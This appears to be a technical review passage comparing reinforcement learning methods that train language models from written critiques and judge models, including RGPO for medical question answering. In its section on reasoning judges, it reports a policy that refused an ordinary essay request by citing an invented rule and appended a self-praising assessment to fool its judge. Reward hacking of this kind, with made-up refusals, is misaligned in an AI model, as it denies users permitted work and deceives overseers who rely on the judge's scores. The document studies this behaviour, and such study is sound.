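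The stability evidence for Critique-GRPO is more direct than for Text2Grad, but it is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that Critique-GRPO kept the policy's entropy higher than GRPO and Dr. GRPO did, with peaks in the first 200 steps and a decline afterwards. They attribute the peaks to unfamiliar refinements and the decline to the policy absorbing them. Higher entropy suggests less collapse of diversity, and results on AIME problems support this reading, since the self-critiquing model was more accurate than the GRPO model at every number of attempts from 1 to 256.

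High entropy can also mean that a policy is degrading. With more than one refinement for every seven first answers, entropy jumped late in training and performance declined. The same happened when Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques. Refinements thus introduce a source of instability that GRPO doesn't have, and using seven first answers per refinement limits it. Entropy curves also don't measure how far the policy drifts from the reference policy, and that drift matters more once the KL penalty is removed.

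There is little evidence on how much results vary across random seeds. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy over three runs and call all differences significant at the 1% level, but they give no spread for the main results. They also tested with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so repeating a test on the same trained model would add almost no information.

### Does this only turn text back into numbers?

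One possible objection is that both methods collect detailed written feedback and then reduce it to rewards of −1, 0 and 1. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classifies reward models by whether their rewards are numerical and, separately, by how finely they divide an answer. Under this classification, Text2Grad makes the reward finer, but PPO still maximizes a numerical quantity.

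Defenders of numerical rewards reply that a single score falls short because it doesn't show which words were at fault, not because it is a number, and that denser scores fix this. The worked example and Text2Grad's results support them. But the ablations show that density alone helps little, since labelling most tokens did much worse than giving one score per answer. The extra scores help when a written critique is first used to decide which words they apply to.

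Word-level rewards also don't show the policy what it should have written instead. In the example about Ana, the label −1 discourages the claim that her brother paid her back, but doesn't indicate that he still owes the money. Omissions are even harder to correct, because missing words can't be given a reward. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a novelist's fear of rejection. GPT-4o marked "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor, apparently because they took up space that the missing point needed. This is a serious limit for summaries, since most critiques in the ILF study concerned missing content.

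Critique-GRPO avoids this part of the objection because the policy reads the whole critique and can add the missing point or correct the fact. The reward only has to indicate whether the new answer is right. But the method does not assign blame to particular words. All tokens of a refinement share one advantage, and the weighting function distinguishes them by how unusual they are, not by whether they are correct. As in RLTF-SD, training therefore also reinforces any faulty step in a refinement that reaches the right answer.

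## Teaching the judge from written feedback, compared with a score-only reward model

Researchers can also use critiques to train the judge. The policy still maximizes a numerical reward with GRPO, but the judge that produces the reward has learned from written assessments instead of bare scores. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) compared both ways of teaching a judge and measured how reliable each judge remained while a policy optimized against it.

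The motivation for teaching a judge from written feedback is that expert assessment is expensive. No program can check a short story or a research plan, and few people can judge one well. An expert might assess a few thousand answers, but reinforcement learning can need scores for a hundred thousand. A cheaper judge therefore has to give most of the scores, and the policy learns to exploit that judge's mistakes.

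### The training loop

The weak judge starts as the same model as the policy, and a much stronger model stands in for the human expert. Training repeats four steps:

1. GRPO trains the policy on the weak judge's scores.
2. Training pauses, either because the expert's scores have started to fall or because a fixed number of steps has passed.
3. The expert critiques and scores fresh answers from the current policy.
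4. The judge learns from these gradings, and the policy's training continues.

Ye and Benton tried this on two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words on a suggested topic, and Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique, deliberated about the score, and then gave a number from 0 to 100. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

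In the other task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment. The training set had about 300 proposals and the test set had 60, all from two programmes that train alignment researchers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a report on each plan and scored it.

### Performance gap recovered

Ye and Benton measured success as the performance gap recovered. With S for the expert's average score, it is

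(S after the method − S before training) / (S after direct training on the expert's scores − S before training).

Direct training used up to about 100,000 expert gradings. It raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans, so recovering half the gap means a gain of 19.5 or 9 points. Even with direct training, the policy's answers eventually lost their variety, and Ye and Benton stopped training by hand when the collapse became too severe. The 100% mark therefore depends partly on their judgement of when to stop.

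The weak judge did poorly without teaching. The policy began to over-optimize within a few hundred steps, though when this happened varied considerably between runs. Ye and Benton had the expert grade a checkpoint every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last one before the decline. That checkpoint had recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans.

They also tried GEPA, a method that improves the prompt instead of the model. A language model uses written feedback on earlier answers to revise the prompt. GEPA's developers say it can outperform reinforcement learning, but here it recovered nothing for stories and 25% for research plans. It used hundreds to thousands of expert gradings, fewer than most of the other methods.

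| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 0% | 25% |
| Weak judge without teaching | 8% | 39% |
| Judge prompted with rubrics | 35% | 35% |
| Judge fine-tuned on full gradings, smaller budgets | 80% | 100% |
| Judge fine-tuned on full gradings, largest budget | 100% | 100% |

### Teaching the judge through its prompt

Putting the expert's guidance in the judge's prompt is the way to teach it that takes the fewest resources. The expert model compared its own gradings of ten answers with the weak judge's, then wrote a rubric to bring the judge's gradings closer to its own. For stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics, kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's, and averaged those scores. Choosing rubrics and watching for over-optimization used most of the expert's gradings.

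With rubrics, the policy recovered up to 35% of the gap on stories using about 3,000 gradings, 50 times fewer than direct training used. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. On research plans, rubrics scored lower than the untaught judge. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance on grading.

Giving the judge complete gradings as examples worked less well than giving it rubrics. A judge prompted with five gradings could agree closely with the expert at first, but the policy over-optimized against it sooner. Using separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35%, until the expert's score dropped sharply at step 700, when the stories became extremely long and began to switch languages. The same approach brought no improvement on research plans.

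### Fine-tuning on full gradings

Fine-tuning used ordinary next-token prediction to teach the judge to reproduce the expert's entire grading, including the critique, the deliberation and the score. For stories, the largest budget was 20,000 gradings before the policy's training began and 10,000 more in each round. It recovered the whole gap with a third of the gradings that direct training used. The smallest budget, 3,000 gradings and then 1,500 per round, recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer gradings than direct training. For research plans, the same small budget recovered the whole gap.

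These savings still leave human experts with a lot of work. A small number of gradings made the story judge agree less with the expert than it had before, so Ye and Benton recommend a large first batch. At 20 minutes per story, one person would need 1,000 hours to write 3,000 critiques.

### The judge that saw only scores

For comparison, Ye and Benton trained a story judge on the expert's scores alone, without the critiques. They added an output layer that predicts a single number, as in a conventional reward model, and used as many graded answers as the largest fine-tuning budget allowed.

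The policy over-optimized against this judge within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the judge's agreement with the expert on the policy's current answers, but the agreement soon fell again, as did the expert's score. The judge trained on full gradings was much more robust. It supported rounds of 800 steps, and the policy recovered the whole gap.

Another experiment removed the scores instead of the critiques. The weak judge read the expert's critique of a story and then wrote its own grading. Ye and Benton discarded gradings that mentioned the critique and fine-tuned the judge to produce the remaining ones from the story alone. Policies trained against this judge recovered about 80% of the gap. The result was the same when the judge also read the expert's deliberation and score, and when it was trained directly on the same number of full gradings.

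The judge taught from critiques alone was more useful than the score-only judge, though it trained on about 15% as many graded answers. It may still have learned about scores, since a critique that calls a story incoherent implies a low one. If the judge can infer scores from critiques, experts may not have to supply them.

### Tracking agreement with the advantage correlation

Ye and Benton used the advantage correlation to follow how well a judge agreed with the expert during training. Under GRPO, only differences between answers to the same prompt affect the policy. They therefore compared the judge's advantages with those that the expert's scores would have given, and averaged the correlation over prompts:

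ρ = E_x { E_y[A_expert · A_judge | x] / (σ_expert(x) · σ_judge(x)) },

where σ is the standard deviation of the advantages on a prompt. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of advantages are exactly proportional and −1 if they are exactly opposed. Suppose an expert and three judges score four stories on the same topic:

| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 | Correlation with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
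| Expert | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | |
| Judge A | 70 | 72 | 74 | 76 | 1.0 |
| Judge B | 72 | 70 | 76 | 74 | 0.6 |
| Judge C | 74 | 76 | 70 | 72 | −0.6 |

Judge A's scores are 18 points too high on average and span a much narrower range, but they would train the policy in the same direction as the expert's. Judge B sometimes ranks the worse of two similar stories higher. Judge C has the same average as the others but would make the policy worse.

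A short derivation connects this correlation to training. Suppose a small update changes the probability of each answer in proportion to the judge's advantage, so that

Δπ(y|x) ≈ η · π(y|x) · A_judge(x, y),

where η sets the size of the update. The expert's average score then changes by about

η · E[R_expert(x, y) · A_judge(x, y)].

Because the judge's advantages average zero on each prompt, this is η times the average covariance of the two judgements. If they tend to rise and fall together, the expert's score should improve.

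The approximation nearly always predicted an increase, even while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that improvements and declines are asymmetric, since a policy can suddenly start writing incoherent or excessively long text. The formula also covers only a small step from the policy's current answers, so it can't detect a flaw in the judge that the policy hasn't yet exploited.

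Even so, the correlation helped distinguish better judges from worse ones made by the same procedure. It usually fell as the policy trained, and fell faster for judges that were easy to exploit. Measuring it reliably took about 1,000 gradings. The expert's inconsistency also limits how high the correlation can go. If true quality and the expert's random error both have a standard deviation of 5 points on some prompt, even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.71.

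Ye and Benton took the fine-tuned judges from successive rounds and trained a new policy from scratch against each one. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on answers close to the original policy's, but after several hundred steps the later judges agreed better. The judges from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, while the judge from the first round, which had seen only the original policy's answers, did not. Fresh gradings therefore helped by covering answers that appear only after optimization, and a test on the original answers would not show this benefit.

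### Other differences between the judges

The score-only judge produced its number directly, while the judge trained on written feedback wrote a critique first and could use it to work out its verdict. The second judge's greater robustness might therefore come from this extra reasoning at the time of scoring, rather than from learning from text, which contains more information than a score.

The untaught judge provides some evidence against that explanation. It also reasoned before scoring, yet the policy over-optimized against it within a few hundred steps. Reasoning alone was therefore not enough, though it might still have been necessary. Ye and Benton did not include a judge that writes a critique but learns only from the expert's scores, which would have separated the two effects.

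The training settings are another possible cause. Ye and Benton trained the new output layer with the settings they had used for fine-tuning on text, and a conventional reward model might need different ones. They also made the comparison only for stories.

The researchers ran each method with one or two random seeds. They consider the variation between runs small compared with the differences between methods, but also report significant variation between runs with identical data. The score-only judge failed in every round, so a single chance failure is unlikely to explain the result, although successive rounds of one run are not independent repetitions.

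Written gradings did not reliably stabilize the policy's updates. With the two smaller budgets for stories, training became unstable in later rounds, which partly explains why the policy stopped at 80%. Ye and Benton suspect that better reinforcement learning settings could have prevented the instability. They kept the settings fixed to make the methods comparable and used no KL penalty.

The expert's critiques may also have been easy to learn from because they were consistent. Opus 4.1 applied the same prompt and the same preferences to every story, whereas several human editors would disagree about style and emphasis. Earlier work has used feedback from people. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, for example, fine-tuned Falcon-40B-Instruct on about 1,000 records of written human feedback. Ye and Benton's loop still needs to be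 tested with human experts.

### Earlier judges that write before they score

Judges that write out their assessments are often called generative reward models. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that their critiques can include reasons and suggestions as well as a score or a choice between answers. The term also covers some models that write no critique and use the probability of a word such as "Yes" as the reward, much as ILF did to select refinements.

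*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) combines a written critique with a conventional output layer for the score. The model first learned to imitate critiques by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. It then wrote its own critiques of the training answers, and the output layer learned to score each answer with the critique included in its input. This design would have suited Ye and Benton's comparison because both judges could have used the same kind of output layer.

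On RewardBench, which tests whether judges pick the better of two answers, critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge and 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. When the judges selected the best of 16 answers, critiques raised the selected answers' win rate by only 1.84 and 0.89 points, as scored by the same Llama model that had supplied the critiques and preference labels. Selecting among 16 answers also puts far less optimization pressure on a judge than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

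Training the output layer on the larger model's critiques instead of the judge's own lowered the best-of-16 win rate by 3.31 and 1.56 points. Both losses are larger than the gains from critiques, so the judges would have done better without critiques. Better critiques are not always better training data, because after training the output layer reads the judge's own critiques, which differ from the larger model's.

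Judges can also learn to reason without being given critiques. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reason about pairs of answers and checked its choices against known preferences. Fine-tuning the model on the reasoning that led to correct choices left its accuracy on in-distribution data almost unchanged, at 67.4% compared with 67.75% before training. When they used DPO to favour reasoning that led to correct choices over reasoning that led to incorrect ones, accuracy rose to 73.9%, about the same as a Bradley-Terry reward model's.

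The advantage of generative reward models appeared on unfamiliar tasks, where Mahan and colleagues report a lead of 10% to 45% over Bradley-Terry models. In one example, a user asked for two ocean animals, and one answer named two while the other named three. The trained judge first criticized the shorter answer for lacking detail, then chose it because it did what the user had asked. *Think-RM* (2025) similarly describes generative reward models as more robust than Bradley-Terry models when data are scarce or the task changes. This robustness is relevant to stability because a policy's answers move away from the judge's training data.

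### Correct verdicts with poor critiques

A judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, so training that rewards only the choice can reinforce a false or irrelevant critique that happened to precede a correct verdict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *EnGRICH* by also grading the critique. They trained a helper model on 12,000 examples with human critiques to list the points a sound critique should cover. The helper then marked each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique.

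With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the quality of the critique is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

An incorrect point adds twice as much to the denominator as a missing one. A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates another scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge receives a reward of 1 plus a multiple of q for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, so it gets nothing for a persuasive critique that supports the wrong answer.

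The helper also graded critiques for 48,000 further pairs that had preference labels but no human critiques. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on all seven judge benchmarks they used. One of those earlier methods, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), rewards a judge for the overlap between its critique and human critiques. However, the seven benchmarks use fixed answers, and Ye and Benton's results show that much can change once a policy optimizes against a judge.

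### Reasoning judges under optimization pressure

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of Ye and Benton's finding. It used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, whose grades were used to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some learned to give only a score. Others learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning and score, then were trained further with reinforcement learning. A third kind reasoned before scoring but learned only from whether its scores matched the gold judge's, a control that Ye and Benton's experiment lacked.

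The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers (100 is perfect) and what happened to policies trained against each judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, score only, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasons, learned from scores | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
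| 4B, reasons, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Scores keep rising |
| 8B, reasons, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Scores keep rising |

This supports the view that the content of the training text matters, not just the opportunity to reason before scoring. The two judges with agreements of 86.0 and 85.9 both reasoned, and the smaller one resisted the hacking because it had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Neither larger score-only judges nor a KL penalty prevented the hacking, though the larger judges delayed it. Judges trained on very short reasoning, averaging about 43 tokens, were also easier to exploit than those trained on longer reasoning.

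But when Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring answers, they found a different kind of failure. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused, citing an invented rule against writing essays. It then marked the end of its response and added an assessment that praised the refusal. The researchers found this strategy consistently in the 100 answers they inspected.

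The gold judge kept rewarding these answers even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. Another judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Training with a judge that ranked pairs of answers instead of scoring them also produced a policy that relied on such tricks. The usual test for over-optimization would not have detected the problem, because the training judge and two stronger judges all gave high ratings.

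The same could happen in Ye and Benton's loop, where the expert that taught the judge also measured the final quality. A judge that closely imitates an expert's reasoning may have the same weaknesses as the expert, and the policy can then exploit them in both. Ye and Benton's recovered gap shows that Claude Opus rated the policy's stories highly, but human readers would have to confirm that the stories were better.

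Written reasoning does not seem to be a general protection against over-optimization, given the failures in the table and the better results of verdict-only judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*.

Whether a policy exploits a flaw in the judge depends on the policy as well as the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that sometimes accept worthless answers to mathematics problems, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". They multiplied how often the untrained policy gave each kind of answer by how often the judge accepted it. This product was a better predictor of which flaw the policy would exploit first than the judge's error rate alone.

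The more accurate of two related judges was exploited more often because it accepted some of these worthless answers much more readily. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and almost never gave such answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to produce them. Their results show which known flaw a policy is likely to find first, but a policy can also develop a strategy that no audit has listed, as the Llama model did with its fictitious rules.

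## Ranked reasoning chains for medical questions (ranking-guided preference optimization)

*RPRO* (Hsu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on medical questions using only the order implied by a judge's scores, which limits the influence of the exact values. The method was first posted in September 2025 as ranked preference reinforcement optimization and later renamed ranking-guided preference optimization (RGPO). The first version, which used a 1.1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, appeared at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on generative AI for health. Later versions train Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google.

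### From five chains to a ranking

The questions come from two public data sets. PubMedQA contains yes/no/maybe questions about the findings of biomedical research papers, and MedQA-USMLE contains multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing examination. For each question, the model writes five reasoning chains, which are step-by-step explanations leading to an answer. A template divides every chain into four steps. For a diagnosis, the model summarizes the case, explains the important findings, compares possible diagnoses and justifies the most likely one.

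A language model acting as judge gives each chain three scores from 0 to 5, for coverage of the question, factual accuracy and redundancy. The pipeline converts the scores to values between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

acceptance = p_coverage · p_accuracy · (1 − p_redundancy).

Hsu and colleagues illustrate the scoring with invented reasoning chains about a man with chronic alcoholism, a seizure and very low blood sodium. The question is which complication urgent treatment might cause, and the answer is osmotic myelinolysis, a form of nerve damage in the brain. The last column shows each score divided by 5, which is assumed to be the conversion.

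| Reasoning, abridged | Coverage | Accuracy | Redundancy | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting sodium too fast can cause osmotic myelinolysis | 4.8 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| Low sodium is dangerous and may affect the brain or nerves | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| There is a sodium problem and a bad outcome | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Multiplying the scores penalizes a serious weakness more than averaging them would. A chain with perfect coverage, no redundancy and an accuracy of zero would average 0.67, but its acceptance is 0. The pipeline revises chains whose acceptance is below 0.6. On the same assumption, a chain with equal scores on all three criteria needs about 4.2 out of 5 on each to reach that threshold. After scoring, the pipeline drops the worst of the five chains and ranks the other four for training.

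All three invented chains reach the correct answer, and most of the real ones probably do too. The prompts in an earlier version of the paper give the model the correct answer and ask it to write the reasoning that leads there. In that case the judge compares explanations of a known answer, so the ranking contains little information about which answer is right.

### The three losses

Like SimPO, RGPO scores each chain by its average log-probability per token, s_j. With the chains numbered from best to worst, the ranking loss is

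L_rank = average over all pairs i < j of log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)/T)),

where the temperature T sets how quickly the loss levels off as the gap grows. Hsu and colleagues contrast RGPO with pairwise methods, but this is the Bradley-Terry loss on every pair in the list, six pairs for four chains, and not the Plackett-Luce loss.

The second loss gives each chain an advantage based on its rank r_j, where 1 is best. For M chains,

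a_j = (M − r_j) − (M − 1)/2, and L_linear = −(1/M) Σ a_j s_j.

Training uses only four of the five chains and gives them advantages of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The paper's equations are written for all five, which would give 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2.

The third loss is a KL penalty with a coefficient β of 0.1. At every token of a chain, it compares the policy's probabilities for all possible next tokens with the reference policy's. This penalty, which DPO's loss lacks, discourages the policy from moving probability to tokens that no chain contains, at least at positions along the stored chains.

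The ranking loss and the linear loss overlap more than their names suggest. A little algebra shows that

Σ a_j s_j = ½ Σ_{i<j} (s_i − s_j),

so the linear loss also rewards a wider gap between every pair. When all four chains start with the same s_j, the two losses push them in exactly the same proportions. They differ later in training. The ranking loss pushes a pair less and less once the policy orders it correctly, while the linear loss keeps pushing with constant strength. DPO's gradient fades too, and without that fading the model could degenerate.

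As written, the total loss has no minimum. A log-probability can fall without limit, so making the worst chain less likely can always lower the linear loss. The KL penalty can't prevent this because it stays finite. Suppose the reference policy gives some token in the worst chain a probability of 0.5. As the trained policy moves that probability towards zero and scales up the others in proportion, the KL divergence at that position rises only to log 2, or about 0.69, while the linear loss falls towards minus infinity. This need not ruin a short run with a small learning rate, and the 1.1-billion-parameter version made only three passes over the data. But the method's stability depends partly on the length of training.

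### What ranks keep and what they discard

A rank depends only on the order of the judge's scores. If the judge is too generous, or uses only the top of its scale, the ranks stay the same. GRPO's advantages are also unaffected by shifting or stretching the scale, but ranks also stay the same under uneven distortions, such as when a judge gives all good chains similar scores and spreads out the bad ones. This is the clearest benefit of converting scores to ranks, since nobody has shown that an acceptance of 0.8 is twice as good as one of 0.4.

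The drawback is that training no longer depends on how much better one chain is than another. The table compares RGPO's advantages with those GRPO would compute from the same acceptance values.

| Acceptance values | GRPO | RGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 |
| 0.90, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 | 1.73, −0.55, −0.58, −0.61 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 |
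| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5, in arbitrary order |

In the top row, differences of a hundredth produce large advantages under both methods, so ranking doesn't stop GRPO's amplification of noise. In the middle row, RGPO reinforces a chain with an acceptance of 0.12 because it came second. GRPO discourages that chain, which seems better. The bottom row is an extreme case, and software could treat ties separately, but the formula can't represent four equally good chains. Revision may make near-ties more common, since it brings weak chains closer in quality to the good ones. LiPO-λ's weights avoid this problem.

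Ranks bound the advantages at 1.5 for four chains, which helps protect against a reward model whose scores have no upper limit. This changes little compared with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so already limits advantages in a group of four to √3, or about 1.73. In larger groups, the rank formula allows larger advantages than GRPO. With eight chains, the limit is 3.5 for ranks and 2.65 for GRPO.

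### Accuracy on examination questions

Gemma 2B trained with RGPO answered 60.23% of PubMedQA questions and 42.38% of MedQA questions correctly without worked examples in the prompt. Hsu and colleagues emphasize that it matched or beat models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. An earlier version of the paper also gives results with one and five worked examples, and the comparison comes out differently there. All figures are accuracy in percent.

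| Model | PubMedQA, no examples | PubMedQA, five | MedQA, no examples | MedQA, one | MedQA, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 58.08 | 58.12 | 20.37 | 43.12 | 51.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.34 | 55.38 | 35.06 | 44.23 | 50.87 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.27 | 55.61 | 40.02 | 50.13 | 52.68 |
| Gemma 2B with RGPO | 60.23 | 62.02 | 42.38 | 46.27 | 51.67 |

Without examples, Gemma 7B does about as well on MedQA as guessing among five options. One worked example more than doubles its accuracy. A single example can't teach a model much medicine, so the models without RGPO training were probably failing at the format, for instance in how they gave their answers. RGPO training had already taught Gemma 2B that format. With five examples, its lead over Gemma 7B shrinks from 22 points to half a point, and GPT-OSS 20B scores higher than it does. The zero-shot comparison therefore exaggerates the result,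 though performing close to these larger models is still good for a 2-billion-parameter model.

PubMedQA accuracy seems to be a weak measure of how capable these models are. The answer is yes for about 55% of the questions in its expert-labelled set, so a model that always answered yes would beat several of the baselines. The smaller LLaMA model in the first version scored 61.95% on PubMedQA, slightly more than the later Gemma model, but only 27.92% on MedQA.

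Several of the comparisons with larger models are not statistically significant. The baselines are also old. Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and the medical models MedAlpaca and Meditron date from 2023, and the most recent, GPT-OSS 20B, from August 2025. Beating them shows that RGPO can make a small model competitive with medical models of an earlier generation, but not how well it would work on a stronger starting model, which might gain less from the templates and revisions.

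### Hospital records

Hsu and colleagues also used de-identified records from Far Eastern Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. The model read a clinician's notes on the patient's complaints and the examination findings, then wrote a diagnosis. They compared it with the physician's diagnosis using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings, and cosine similarity, which compares a single embedding of each sentence.

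Without worked examples, RGPO reached a BERTScore of 0.879 and a cosine similarity of 0.423. Among the other models, Vicuna 7B had the highest BERTScore, at 0.872, and BioMistral 7B had the highest cosine similarity, at 0.398. With five examples, RGPO's cosine similarity rose to 0.528, while no other model exceeded 0.405. RGPO's lead in cosine similarity is substantial, but the models' BERTScores differ little.

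Similar wording is also a weak sign of a correct diagnosis, since "acute kidney failure" and "acute liver failure" share most of their words. The current version of the paper adds a comparison of ICD-10 codes, the international standard codes for diseases. Codes are a better test because a diagnosis of the wrong organ gets a different code even if the wording is similar.

The published cases also raise doubt about how much diagnosis the task requires. In one, the notes already mention "possible improved myocarditis", and the correct answer is mild myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. In another, the examination findings record that an artificial lens has slipped, which is also the diagnosis. In the third, the notes list the chronic gum disease and the ulcer that make up the physician's assessment. A model could do well on such records by finding and repeating the right phrase.

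The reasoning in the myocarditis case also contains an error. The notes describe possible mild pericarditis on the patient's electrocardiogram, but the model writes that the electrocardiogram is normal. Its diagnosis still matches the physician's, so neither similarity score reflects the mistake. A PubMedQA example has a subtler flaw. The question is whether body mass index influences survival after stomach cancer surgery, but the background knowledge step states that it does, and the remaining steps derive the answer from that statement. Both examples come from the trained model, and Hsu and colleagues present them as successes.

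### What the ablation shows about ranking

In RGPO, training on a ranked list barely helped on its own. It raised the PubMedQA score from 55.59% to 56.09% but lowered the MedQA score from 36.05% to 35.18%. An earlier version of the paper reported higher scores for RGPO without refinement, 59.29% on PubMedQA and 37.53% on MedQA, but the configuration may have been different.

The prompts that supply the correct answer may explain this. If all four chains end in the same answer, the linear loss raises that answer's probability in the two better chains and lowers it in the two worse ones. These effects roughly cancel because the advantages add up to zero. The model still learns to prefer one style of explanation over another, which may make its reasoning more complete without changing many answers.

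Refinement, the revision of weak chains before training, seems to matter more. The next table compares three ways of training on refined chains. Macro F1 combines precision and recall into one score for each answer category, then averages those scores, so "maybe" counts as much as "yes" on PubMedQA.

| Training on refined chains | PubMedQA accuracy | PubMedQA macro F1 | MedQA accuracy | MedQA macro F1 |
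|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the best chains | 57.43 | 40.53 | 37.08 | 23.72 |
| DPO | 59.90 | 42.72 | 38.26 | 24.35 |
| RGPO | 60.23 | 51.78 | 42.38 | 30.51 |

On PubMedQA, DPO's accuracy is 0.33 points below RGPO's, which is within the spread across random seeds that Hsu and colleagues report for the full method. On MedQA, RGPO leads by 4.1 points, which is the best evidence in the paper that RGPO's losses help. RGPO also leads by 9 points in macro F1 on PubMedQA. Since accuracy is nearly equal there, RGPO probably recognizes more of the "no" and "maybe" cases and misses more of the "yes" cases. However, the paper's text gives a different macro F1 for the same RGPO setting, 55.83, so I put less weight on that measure.

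Even RGPO's lead over DPO on MedQA doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. DPO trained on pairs of one good and one poor chain, while RGPO used four chains per question, so it had more training text. RGPO also scored chains differently and used an explicit KL penalty. DPO on all six pairs from the four chains would be a fairer baseline, since DPO on all pairs performed as well as the Plackett-Luce loss in the LiPO experiments.

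It's also unclear why ranking should help only when combined with refinement. Refined chains may be accurate enough for their order to reflect real differences in reasoning, whereas the order of unrefined chains could depend on superficial flaws. It's just as conceivable that revision makes chains more alike and their ranks noisier. Measuring how often the judge gives the same ranking on a second reading, before and after revision, would help decide between these explanations.

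### The claim that RGPO is stable

Hsu and colleagues use rank-based advantages because GRPO is sensitive to its settings, which they say can make training converge unreliably or even diverge. GRPO does have documented problems, but the three works they cite for this are from 2015, 2016 and 2022, so they can't have tested GRPO, which dates from 2024. The works are about older policy gradient methods, and one is a theoretical analysis of entropy regularization. The paper also says GRPO uses entropy regularization to stabilize learning, but the standard version relies on a KL penalty and limits on the size of each update.

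The direct evidence on stability is a set of training curves for the KL divergence, pairwise loss, ranking loss and total loss. They fall smoothly on PubMedQA, MedQA and the hospital records, which is good evidence that these runs did not diverge. Hsu and colleagues also claim that ranking groups of chains reduces the strong fluctuations typical of pairwise learning, but the paper shows no DPO or GRPO curves for comparison.

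RGPO's training curves should also be smooth, because it prepares a set of ranked chains and then trains on them, much as DPO trains on stored pairs, and its advantages are the same four numbers for every question. A falling total loss is particularly weak evidence, as it was for DPO, because the linear loss keeps falling as long as the policy widens the gaps.

In a more useful set of experiments, Hsu and colleagues tried four values of β from 0 to 0.2, between two and eight chains per question, and acceptance thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8. Performance was generally best at the defaults (a β of 0.1, five chains and a threshold of 0.6), and declined slightly with more than five chains. The same defaults worked on all three data sets, which is mildly encouraging. But there are no matching experiments for GRPO or DPO, so these can't show that RGPO is less sensitive to its settings than those methods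 are. If the researchers chose the defaults on the same questions they used for the final results, those results also somewhat overstate RGPO's performance.

Two of the paper's explanations for these results don't fit the method as described. The paper says a small β makes the model underfit the preferences, but β controls only the KL penalty in the loss, and a smaller penalty leaves the policy freer to follow the preferences. The paper also says low acceptance thresholds cause too much revision, but if the pipeline revises chains that fall below the threshold, a low threshold should lead to fewer revisions. The best settings may still be right, but the reasons given for them are a poor basis for predicting what would happen on another model.

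Over-optimization is hard to assess from these experiments. The accuracy scores come from answer keys, so the policy can't raise them by producing text the judge prefers, which is a strength of the evaluation. But the scores cover only final answers, and no independent judge or clinician tracked the quality of the reasoning during training. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that well-structured but incorrect reasoning can pass their filter, and that a judge with biases similar to the model's may reinforce confident errors. Ranking doesn't prevent this, because a judge that prefers a fluent but false explanation will rank it first. The paper also doesn't report whether the length or diversity of the chains collapsed.

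A fairly simple experiment that is missing would train Gemma 2B with GRPO twice, once with the acceptance values as rewards and once with rewards for correct answers, which take almost no extra work to compute from the answer keys. Running each method with several seeds and a few learning rates would show whether GRPO is as fragile on these questions as the paper assumes. Applying GRPO's formula to the same stored chains would separate the effect of ranks from the effect of training on fixed data.

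## Critiques and rubrics in medical training, and what carries over between domains

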